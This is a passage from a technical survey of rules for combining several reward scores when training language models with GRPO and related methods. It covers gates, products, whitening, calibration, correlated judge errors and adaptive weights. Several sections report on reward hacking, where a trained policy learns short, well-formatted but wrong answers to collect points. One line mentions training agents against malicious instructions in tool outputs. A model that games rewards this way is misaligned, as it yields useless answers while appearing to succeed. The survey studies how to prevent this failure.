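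They also prove that, in an idealised version of GRPO, any rule that treats two yes-or-no rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one ends up favouring the easier reward. The theorem does not apply to the product or the minimum, because they give no credit for earning only one reward. This means that, unlike the gate, they give no credit for a correct answer that is too long.

The gate that Liu and colleagues tested had no effect on average accuracy under GRPO. The difference from the example above may come from the length limit, which was 4,000 tokens in their tests and 200 in the example. Many correct answers fit within 4,000 tokens, and when most responses can satisfy both rewards, giving one up brings little gain.

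*FACES* (2026) compares several rules without training, by sampling five emotional-support responses to each of 369 prompts and ranking the same responses under each rule. When the average ranked them, 2.4% of the top quarter (11 responses) were critical failures. There were none in the top quarter under the geometric mean, the minimum or a gate. The responses selected by the average had slightly higher mean scores for strategy and outcome than those selected by the geometric mean or the minimum, but those selected by the gate had higher scores than all three.

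Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the closest recent experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness. They tuned their transformed reward to maximize its win rate against the plain sum but did not tune the sum's weights, so their result shows only that an untuned sum can be improved.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would train a current model for helpfulness and harmlessness under each rule, using the same reward models and a training set with many requests where the two conflict. Researchers would tune the weights of the sum as much as the thresholds of the other rules. They would compare policies at equal KL divergence from the base policy, over several runs, and repeat the comparison with a more complete set of criteria. Before training, they would commit to measuring average quality and the rate of severe failures, both judged by human raters who don't know which rule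 produced each response.

If a conjunction reduced severe failures without lowering average quality, even people who let strengths offset weaknesses would have a reason to use it. If a well-tuned sum did equally well on both measures, the only objections to addition would be about values. If the conjunction reduced severe failures but lowered average quality, the developer would have to decide how much average quality to give up to prevent a severe failure. Raters could help by choosing between pairs of responses in which one is safer and the other more useful. A weight would describe their values well if enough added usefulness always led them to choose the less safe response. If no amount did, the developer would need a limit instead.

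## Can separate scores be treated as comparable, independent probabilities?

If every property must hold, the developer needs to estimate the probability that a given response has them all. Adding log-probabilities gives the log of that probability only if each score is an accurate probability and the judgements are independent for a given prompt and response.

### What separate probabilities leave open

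If property i holds with probability pᵢ, it fails with probability 1 − pᵢ. The probability that at least one property fails lies between the largest of these failure probabilities and their sum. The probability that all of them hold is therefore at most the smallest pᵢ and at least 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ), or zero if that is negative. The table applies these bounds to properties that each hold with probability 0.9.

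| Number of properties | Lowest possible | Product | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

With ten properties, the value is lowest if a different tenth of the raters objects to each property, so that nobody accepts the response on all ten. It is highest if the same tenth objects to every property. The ten scores are the same in both cases.

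Whether the product is right depends partly on who judges the response. If a different, randomly chosen rater judges each property, the verdicts on a given response are independent by design. But a user judges the whole response, and some users are stricter than others. Suppose half of all users would accept it on each property independently with probability 0.95, and the other half with probability 0.5. The average probability is 0.725, and multiplying it across ten properties gives 4%. In fact, 30% of users would accept the response on all ten, nearly all of them from the lenient half.

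Wang and colleagues found that the more helpful responses from their base policy tended to be less harmless. Such a correlation across responses does not by itself make the product of the two scores wrong for any one response.

### Counting one fault several times

Independence is least plausible for rubrics, because their criteria often overlap. Suppose a response has one fault, and each criterion that covers it gives a score of 0.2. If three criteria cover the fault instead of one, a plain sum deducts 2.4 points instead of 0.8. The sum of log-probabilities falls by 4.8 instead of 1.6, so at γ = 1 the response's odds relative to a faultless one shrink by a factor of 125 instead of 5. The minimum is 0.2 in both cases. A gate adds no extra penalty either, but each added criterion is another chance to reject a good response by mistake. If three criteria each wrongly fail a good response 5%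 of the time, independently, the gate rejects 14% of good responses.

Overlap can also reverse a ranking. In the next table, the first two criteria are the same requirement in different words and always get the same verdict.

| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 (same as 1) | Criterion 3 | Product | True chance of passing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

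Overlapping criteria can also reward the same feature more than once. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example about longer opening hours. One response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but a less informative response gets a higher score because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

*MatrixReward* (2026) reduces the weight of criteria whose results are highly correlated across the sampled responses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training to limit reward hacking, and groups similar ones so that they drop out together. If each criterion drops out half the time, three copies of a requirement all disappear 12.5% of the time when dropped independently, but 50% of the time when grouped. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), by contrast, has a model write criteria in several roles and removes only exact duplicates, because a requirement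 that several roles propose independently may be important.

### Removing the correlation

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, tried a statistical correction called whitening, which turns correlated rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them. Take two standardised rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, and a correlation of ρ between them. After whitening, the weight that actually applies to the second reward is

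½ · [(a + b)/√(1 + ρ) − (a − b)/√(1 − ρ)].

At ρ = 0, the weight equals b. As ρ rises, the second term grows, and once ρ exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), the weight becomes negative, so the policy gets a higher reward by doing worse on the second property. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens when the correlation exceeds 0.55.

This happened when they trained a model on mathematics problems with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for format, whose correlation was about 0.98. The format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. In tool-calling tests with three or four rewards, whitened training reached a reward about 4% higher than GDPO did, but accuracy on new problems was no better. The method also changed how the rewards were normalised, so the higher training reward may not come from whitening.

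Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is appropriate only under one interpretation of the weights. If the weights represent how much the developer values each raw reward, correlation requires no correction. Correct answers may really be better formatted, and a developer who wants both correctness and good formatting has no reason to discount either. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) uses a different form of whitening, which takes the scores in order and keeps only the part of each that the earlier scores cannot predict. A general preference score comes last, after the rubric's own dimensions, so that it does not reward the same aspects twice.

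### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria matter only if another one is met. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. One criterion asks the response to explain that a potassium level of 3.9 mmol/L is normal, and another asks it to conclude that low potassium is probably not the main cause of the symptoms. A flat weighted sum would give full credit for the second criterion even if the response stated the conclusion without correctly explaining the test result.

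Their method, GEAR, works in four steps:

1. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and its rubric and draws arrows from "parent" criteria to the "child" criteria that depend on them. Each arrow has a retention factor λ, the share of the child's score that survives if the parent fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for an activation link, where the child applies only if the parent holds.
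2. During training, a judge gives each criterion a score pᵢ between 0 and 1.
3. A criterion without parents keeps its score, so qᵢ = pᵢ. For any other, GEAR multiplies pᵢ by qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λ for each parent j.
4. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores qᵢ, divided by the total of the positive weights.

The potassium link is a strong prerequisite. This comparison of the rules uses equal weights and invented scores. Under the hard gate, the child earns no credit if the parent scores below 0.5.

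| Response | Parent score | Child score | Flat sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the result and draws the conclusion | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Explains the result only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Draws the conclusion only | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

In the last row, the child's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25.

Lv and colleagues trained two models with GRPO on medical, writing and legal prompts, changing only the aggregation rule. A larger judge model then scored the results against each benchmark's rubrics. The table gives averages over the three benchmarks and three training runs.

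| Policy | Flat sum | Hard gate | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

The gain depends on placing the arrows sensibly. On the Qwen model, randomly rearranging them lowered the score to 65.6, slightly below the flat sum. Writing each condition into the text of the child criterion and using a flat sum scored 69.9, so better-written criteria alone provided more than half of the improvement. Human annotators preferred GEAR's responses in 73% of non-tied comparisons, but they judged how well the responses fitted the rubric and did not check the facts as experts.

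GEAR does less to fix the independence assumption than its probabilistic form suggests. A flat sum of accurate probabilities already gives the correct expected number of points, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the parts are independent. GEAR changes which points a response deserves, but its final step is still a weighted sum, so high scores on some criteria can offset low scores on unrelated ones. It also does not correct double counting, because its instructions rule out arrows between criteria that merely discuss similar content. Step 3 adds a small independence assumption of its own when a criterion has several parents, although 70% of the dependent criteria had only one.

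A misplaced arrow can prevent a penalty from applying when it should. One example in the instructions makes "Mentions the patient is pregnant" the activating parent of a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. If the judge scores the parent on the response's own words, a response that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the drug is not penalized. The condition should be that the patient is pregnant, even if the response doesn't mention it. Annotators audited 180 arrows and found 91.7% valid, but they did not look for missing arrows.

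### Errors that reward models share

Even if two properties are unrelated, the models that score them may make the same mistakes. Suppose each model wrongly passes a certain kind of bad response 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both pass it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both pass it 4.6% of the time (0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9). Training makes this worse, because the policy learns to produce the responses that both models wrongly accept.

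Judges that answer the same question can make strongly correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judge models. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation, the nine are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

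These results concern several opinions on one question. For several properties, the nearest equivalent is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a piece of work influences each separate rating. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in essay scoring. The judges' raw scores on different traits had correlations of 0.48 to 0.79, but most of that reflected real similarities in quality across traits, since good writers tend to be good at several things. After a statistical model had explained as much of the scores as it could, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. One group of trained human raters had almost none, and another had about as much as the average LLM judge.

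Removing real correlation between traits from the scores would discard information. A halo effect, however, is an error. A response that impresses the judge passes several tests at once, which makes the requirement to pass every test less strict than it looks. The usual precaution is to judge each criterion in a separate call, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does for this reason. But separate calls to the same model still share its systematic errors. The test of RVPO with a corrupted judge could not detect this problem, because the judge's errors were random and affected only one criterion.

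### What miscalibration does to each rule

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed pass rate, so that 80% of responses scored 0.8 pass. Researchers usually measure the mismatch by sorting scores into bands, comparing the average score in each band with the actual pass rate, and averaging the gaps. The result is called the expected calibration error.

An overconfident model pushes its scores towards 0 and 1. In the next table, response C has true pass probabilities of 0.3 on helpfulness and 0.8 on harmlessness, and response D has 0.8 and 0.35. The last two columns show the results when the harmlessness model doubles every logit, which gives harmlessness scores of 0.94 for C and 0.22 for D.

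| Rule | C, calibrated | D, calibrated | C, overconfident | D, overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 0.54 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 0.15 |
| Sum of probabilities | 1.10 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.02 |
| Product (same order as the sum of logs) | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Gate: harmlessness of at least 0.5 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The first four rules all reverse their ranking of the two responses, although the harmlessness model still ranks them correctly on harmlessness. Only the gate is unaffected, because doubling a logit never moves a score across 0.5. A gate at 0.9 would have been affected, since C would have failed it before the doubling and passed it after. For the sum of logits, halving the weight on harmlessness undoes the error. For the other rules, the developer has to correct the score before combining it.

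### How well calibrated the scores are

Judge models can be poorly calibrated without such a correction. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found calibration errors of 39 to 47 percentage points for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, across three measures of its confidence. Many of the judges gave most of their answers with 90–100% confidence but were right much less often. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) examined process reward models, which estimate from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. These models consistently overestimated the chance of success, and the overestimate was larger when a weaker model had written the solution or the problems were harder. The same reward model can therefore have a different error for each policy trained against it.

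Training and correction can make a reward model's probabilities much more accurate. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters had a calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 5.2% for a version trained to predict probabilities. *WildReward* (2026) used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, so that σ(a × score difference + b) matches how often the model picks the better response. Confidence and accuracy then differed by less than 3% on average.

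Average calibration across prompts can hide errors that matter for training, because training compares responses to the same prompt. *InfAlign* used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then plotted the scores against their ranks. The scores were miscalibrated on most prompts, and the size of the error varied between prompts, so one pair of fitted numbers cannot correct it. The same numbers may also not work on a new subject. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task transfers to another.

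### Equal weights, unequal influence

Fan and colleagues examine judges that are more decisive about some criteria than others. They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion with a larger gain has more influence on the total, even if all the weights are equal.

If three criteria have gains of 5, 5 and 30, and unmet criteria score 0, a response that meets only the third scores 30 and beats one that meets the first two, which scores 10. Fan and colleagues split such differences in total score into three parts: the lead the better response would have if all gains were equal, the effect of the unequal gains, and noise. Here, equal gains would give the response that meets two criteria a lead of 13.3, but the unequal gains change the difference by −33.3, leaving it at −20.

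Rescaling every criterion so that its gain is 1 makes the scores comparable, but it made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it, even though they used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. With Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset with a label for every criterion, the share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B on a second dataset, RubricHub-6, it fell from 37.0% to 22.0%. Dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion, so rescaling gives the least reliable scores more influence.

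Converting the log-odds to probabilities limits extreme scores but compresses them too much. Between 57% and 94% of the judges' probabilities were above 0.98 or below 0.02. When a count of yes-or-no verdicts put two responses in the wrong order, adding the probabilities instead corrected at most 15% of the mistakes. In this respect the probabilities behave like binary verdicts, but they are far better at breaking ties.

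Fan and colleagues' alternative, Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), sets its limits from the scores in the group of responses. It sorts all the log-odds in the group and tries every way of splitting them into a lower and an upper cluster. It keeps the split that puts the scores closest to the medians of their clusters, then moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median. For scores of −12, −6, −5, 4, 5 and 15, the best split is in the middle, with medians −6 and 5, so −12 becomes −6 and 15 becomes 5. The reward is the average of the clipped scores.

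| Groups ranked perfectly | Log-odds | Probabilities | DCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 74.6% | 77.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 13.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 36.1% | 42.1% |

Switching to the better judge helped much more than changing the rule, but the rule mattered more in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The model's WritingBench score rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with log-odds, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with DCC, averaged over three runs. Probabilities beat log-odds here, even though they had ranked slightly fewer RubricHub-6 groups perfectly with the same judge. Ranking accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a reward trains a policy.

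The log-sigmoid of a score is roughly the score itself when the score is well below zero, and roughly zero when it is well above. One of their side experiments tested a cruder rule with that shape, replacing every positive score with zero. Perfect rankings on PointRubric fell from 75.3% to 32.4% with Mistral-7B but rose from 84.9% to 85.6% with Qwen3.6-27B. The true log-sigmoid would probably do better with Mistral, because it preserves small differences above zero that can break ties. When they capped the scores at the group's upper median instead of zero, the figures were 77.5% and 86.6%, slightly better than full DCC. This supports taking the reference value from the policy's own responses, even when log-odds supply a natural zero.

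### Why a ranking may survive false assumptions

Defenders of the log-probability sum can reply that training does not need the true chance of passing every test, because the optimal policy depends only on the ratios between responses to the same prompt. If the product is too low by the same factor for every response, the factor cancels. If ten criteria are exact copies of one another, the sum is 10 · log p instead of log p. This keeps the responses in the same order and affects the optimal policy in the same way as dividing γ by ten, which a developer can reverse. The order can be wrong when the overlap is uneven, as with responses A and B above.

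Yazdani and colleagues assume instead that verdicts are independent only among responses of equal quality. When quality varies, the verdicts are related. Using the verdicts on other criteria, their method identified which of two responses met a given criterion 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Their model accounts for this relationship and uses it to estimate each response's quality.

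The available results partly support the defenders. In Fan and colleagues' tests on PointRubric, adding probabilities ordered 93.5% of pairs correctly with Mistral-7B and 96.9% with Qwen3.6-27B, despite the saturation. But the correct order was based on the number of criteria met, which suits a sum better than a conjunction. The responses also came from models that had not trained against the judge, whereas training against a judge pushes a policy towards the judge's errors. Wang and colleagues' best-of-k results are more relevant, because their sum found more responses that passed on both properties, even though they did not check that the judgements were independent. But they used only two properties, and the possible error grows with the number of properties.

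Some developers need the probability itself, not just a good ranking, for example to promise that 95% of responses are acceptable in every respect. If ten properties each score 0.9, the chance that all ten hold could be anything from 0 to 90%. The developer can instead ask raters whether each response is good on every property at once and train a model on those answers. This requires no assumption about independence, but it brings back a single pooled score, and the developer has to collect new labels whenever the list of properties changes.

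## Is the fault in the addition or in how training rescales the scores?

Even with sound scores and a sensible rule for combining them, training can go wrong because the algorithm rescales the reward before using it to update the policy. When a policy trained on a sum neglects one property, the addition itself may be at fault, in which case the developer needs another rule, such as a gate or a soft minimum. But if the rescaling or the fixed weights are at fault, the developer can keep the sum and repair the training. Several teams took the second view in 2026.

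### What GRPO does to a total

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses and adds up each response's rewards to get a total, R. The advantage of response j is

Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the group. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

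Suppose two pass-or-fail rewards score a group of two responses. If one response fails both tests and the other passes one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response instead passes both tests, the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41. The advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71, so passing both tests gets no more reinforcement than passing one.

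Dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage in the group by the same factor, so it can change how much the prompt counts compared with others but not how its responses rank. Ties between responses with equal totals come from the addition alone.

### Standardising each reward first

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed GDPO in January 2026 to make passing both tests count for more than passing one. GDPO standardises each reward separately, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts. Before that rescaling, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, because only one reward varies. Totals of 0 and 2 give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41, because both rewards vary and each contributes ±0.71.

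The paper also claims that GDPO can distinguish between responses whose totals all tie. In its example, three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. But the standardised scores on the two rewards are equal and opposite, so they cancel and every advantage is zero, as under GRPO. The same happens with any two equally weighted rewards whose totals tie across a whole group. GDPO can distinguish between the responses in such a group only if there are three or more rewards.

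GDPO still sums the rewards, but their effective weights change from group to group, because dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges a reward's influence. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and 15 are within a length limit. After standardisation, being short adds 4.0 to a response's score and being correct adds 1.9, so a short wrong answer scores higher than a long correct one. If only 2 responses are correct and 8 are short, being correct adds 2.9 and being short adds 1.9, so the order reverses. Under GRPO with equal weights, the short wrong answer and the long correct one tie in both groups.

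The table gives Liu and colleagues' results, except for the 7B mathematics run already described. For tool calls, the second property is correct format; for the other tasks, it is staying within 4,000 tokens. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the programming figures are averages over four.

| Task and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, GDPO | Second property, GRPO | Second property, GDPO |
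|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.2% | 32.8% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B | 39.2% | 40.9% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.8% | 55.0% | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 70.6% | 70.9% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Programming, two rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 60.9% | 63.4% | 87.7% | 87.9% |
| Programming, three rewards, DeepSeek-R1-7B | 61.9% | 62.0% | 84.5% | 87.9% |

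GDPO did better than GRPO in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly. The third programming reward was for code that runs without errors, and GDPO reduced the share of programs with errors from 14.2% to 12.8%. In the 1.5B mathematics run, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 of the 500 steps while GDPO's kept rising, so part of the gap comes from GRPO's late decline.

A simpler fix is to subtract the mean but not divide by the standard deviation. The two example groups then get advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calls with the 1.5B model. Accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's, and none of the outputs had the correct format. The format failures probably arose because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Without the division, a group whose outputs differ only in format produces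 a much weaker update than one whose outputs differ in correctness.

### Reruns by other teams

Later papers used GDPO as a baseline, and their results match NVIDIA's more closely on tool calls than on mathematics. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, trained the same two Qwen2.5 models on tool calls, and GDPO beat GRPO by 1.9 and 1.1 points on accuracy and 16.1 and 7.8 points on format. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, found GDPO ahead on the 1.5B model (33.8% against 32.6%) but behind on the 3B model (35.6% against 36.3%).

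On mathematics, Zheng and colleagues found GDPO 0.8 to 1.4 points less accurate than GRPO on all three models they trained, although it produced fewer overlong answers. GRPO also led by 0.3 to 1.3 points on the share of answers that were both correct and within the length limit, which is the natural measure for a developer who wants both properties. These results come from step 50, so they would not show a decline like the one NVIDIA saw after step 400.

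The rerun in *DVAO*, by Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, is harder to reconcile. They trained the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a length limit. GRPO on the summed reward reached average accuracies of 39.0% and 46.3%. GDPO reached only 13.4% and 14.7%, well below the untrained models, although almost all its answers met the limit. Averaging the standardised rewards without GDPO's final batch-wide rescaling gave 38.8% and 45.4%, so standardising each reward separately did not cause the collapse. Either the final rescaling did or the runs failed for some other reason. Liu and colleagues, however, had found that leaving out the final rescaling sometimes made training fail.

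### Keeping the sum and changing the divisor

DVAO weights each standardised reward by its standard deviation in the group, as well as by the developer's fixed weight. Jiang and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to rewards with a stronger signal. But multiplying a standardised reward by its standard deviation undoes the division, which leaves

A = [w₁(r₁ − mean of r₁) + … + wₙ(rₙ − mean of rₙ)] / (w₁σ₁ + … + wₙσₙ).

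DVAO's numerator is the weighted sum of the rewards minus its mean, as in GRPO, so the two methods rank the responses in a group in the same order and differ only in the divisor. DVAO's divisor is at least as large as GRPO's, and the gap is greatest when the rewards conflict. A model trained with DVAO therefore learns less than it would with GRPO from prompts where one reward rises as the other falls.

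*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the sum. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward. The variance of that total is the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with a large numerical range dominates the divisor. In the paper's three-reward example, one reward accounts for 91% of the variance. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations, which do not depend on the rewards' ranges, and divides by the square root of their sum. The paper proves that, apart from the KL penalty, this changes only the size of each group's update, not its direction.

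The next table applies each method to the two-response example, with equal weights.

| Method | Divisor | Totals 0 and 1 | Totals 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Standard deviation of the total | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
| GRPO without division | None | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| GDPO, before batch rescaling | Each reward's own standard deviation | ±0.71 | ±1.41 |
| DVAO | Weighted average of the standard deviations | ±0.71 | ±0.71 |
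| CorrGRPO | Square root of the summed correlations | ±0.5 | ±0.5 |

Neither DVAO nor CorrGRPO distinguishes the two groups, yet both papers report better results than GDPO. If those results hold, GRPO's failure to distinguish totals of 1 and 2 in such small groups cannot be the main reason it does badly with several rewards.

In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, mathematics accuracy with the 4B model was 39.0% for GRPO applied to the sum and 42.2% for DVAO. With the 8B model, it was 46.3% for GRPO and 47.5% for DVAO. Nearly every DVAO answer met the length limit. On tool calls, DVAO gained 5.6 points with a 3B model and 4.6 with a 7B model. When Zheng and colleagues reran DVAO, its mathematics accuracy was within 0.8 points of GRPO's on all three models. On tool calls, it beat GDPO with the 3B model but not with the 1.5B model.

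Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes to write programs, using seven rewards. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate over four benchmarks at every size. With the 7B model it reached 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. One possible reason is that CorrGRPO keeps more of the developer's weighting, which was 0.6 for passing every test and 0.05 for correct format. If the responses in one group differ only in whether they pass every test, and the responses in another differ only in format, GRPO gives the two groups updates of similar size, while CorrGRPO makes the first update about twelve times larger.

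Their other results vary more. On tool calls, CorrGRPO beat GRPO with all three models, but only by one to three examples on the paper's own 80-example test. The largest gains came from training agents to finish a task while resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On Agent Security Bench, which the models had not trained on, a score that combines usefulness and security rose from 31.4% to 47.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% with Qwen3-8B.

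### Changing the weights during training

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Yuan, Fan and colleagues blame fixed weights. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, giving equal weight to accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2.

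The policy had learned to write short, well-formatted, wrong answers, which earn two points out of three. Once such answers fill most groups, GRPO has few correct ones to compare them with, so the policy has little chance to recover. The paper calls this "aggregation-induced reward hacking", because it can happen even if every reward measures what it should.

Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), still adds the rewards but recalculates the weights as training proceeds. Each reward's priority is the product of three factors:

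- Its shortfall, softplus(5 × (average of all the rewards' means − this reward's mean)). The function softplus(z) = log(1 + e^z) is near zero for very negative z and close to z for large z.
- Its instability, 1 plus its standard deviation divided by its mean.
- Its lack of progress, softplus(−5 × the recent change in its mean).

AMRP smooths these statistics over time and scales the priorities so that the weights average 1. Suppose three pass-or-fail rewards have steady means of 0.3 for accuracy and 0.95 each for format and length. The weights become 2.67 for accuracy and 0.17 for each of the others. A short, well-formatted, wrong answer then earns 0.33 instead of 2, and a correct answer that fails on both format and length earns 2.67 instead of 1.

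The table gives average test scores over three sets of mathematics problems. DRBO is an earlier method that changes the weights by a single rule, which here favours the rewards that have recently improved most.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO | 51.1 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
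| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP had by far the best accuracy and the lowest mean score of the trained models. With fixed equal weights, the policy is trained to maximise the sum of the three scores, which is three times their mean. A developer who valued the three properties equally should therefore prefer the policy trained with fixed weights and would have no reason to call its behaviour reward hacking. AMRP beats fixed weights only if accuracy carries more than about 51% of the total weight, and beats DRBO only above about 73%. Many developers would weight accuracy that heavily, since a neatly formatted wrong answer is useless. But then equal weights don't describe their values, and part of the fault lies in the choice of weights.

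The same table also contains evidence against the training algorithm. A policy trained on the equal sum should end up with the highest equal sum, but DRBO's mean score was more than five points higher than the equal-weight run's. Fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the others also beat equal weights on all three scores, with 45.9 for accuracy and about 97 for format and length. So the equal-weight run did not maximize the equal sum, at least on the test problems. The comparison includes no other fixed weights, and with weights of 1.5 and 0.75, a short, well-formatted, wrong answer still ties with a correct answer that fails on format and length.

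AMRP's advantage was clearer in the other experiments. With DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, it raised accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6, and its mean was slightly higher than with fixed weights. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained to answer questions with citations, the average of correctness and citation quality rose from 59.2 to 75.6. With rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which mostly rise together, the gain was only about half a point.

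### Opposite advice about a reward that is nearly mastered

SAW also changes the weights during training, making each proportional to the reward's standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean. He and colleagues want to reduce the influence of rewards that the policy has nearly mastered, because the remaining differences may be noise. In their example, four responses have almost the same score on a nearly mastered reward, and only one of them scores above zero on a second reward. That response is 0.05 below the group's average on the nearly mastered reward, while another is 0.05 above it. GDPO rescales these gaps to −1.41 and +1.41. The response that earned the second reward gets 1.73 for it, but its total is still only 0.32, compared with 0.84 for the other response.

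Adding SAW improved tool-calling accuracy in all four comparisons, by 1.0 and 0.1 points with GRPO and by 0.2 and 1.0 points with GDPO. It also raised the combined score for quality and conciseness on summaries of Reddit posts, from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO.

Zheng and colleagues do the reverse with density-aware reward aggregation (DARA). A reward affects GDPO's update only in groups where the responses' scores on it differ. In each such group of G responses, the squares of the standardised scores add up to G − 1, so a reward's total influence is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. DARA compensates by multiplying each reward by √(largest share / its own share), capped at 5. Its main version applies this factor only to positive advantages.

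Suppose 99% of responses meet the length limit and 50% are correct, with the same rates on every prompt. SAW gives length about a tenth of the weight of correctness, while DARA, with groups of 16, gives length 2.6 times the weight of correctness. DARA's heavier weight on length is wise if the developer wants to eliminate the last overlong answers, but not if those answers are noise.

As DARA's weighting implies, its main version reached 99% length compliance sooner than GDPO on DeepSeek-R1-7B, at step 56 compared with step 142. At step 50, it had the highest share of answers that were both correct and within the limit on the two DeepSeek models, but plain GRPO had the highest share on Qwen3-4B (60.5% against 59.7%). A fixed weight of 5 on length also led to fewer overlong answers on the 1.5B model, but it lowered accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%, which suggests that adjusting the weight over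 time has some value.

### The same sum under three algorithms

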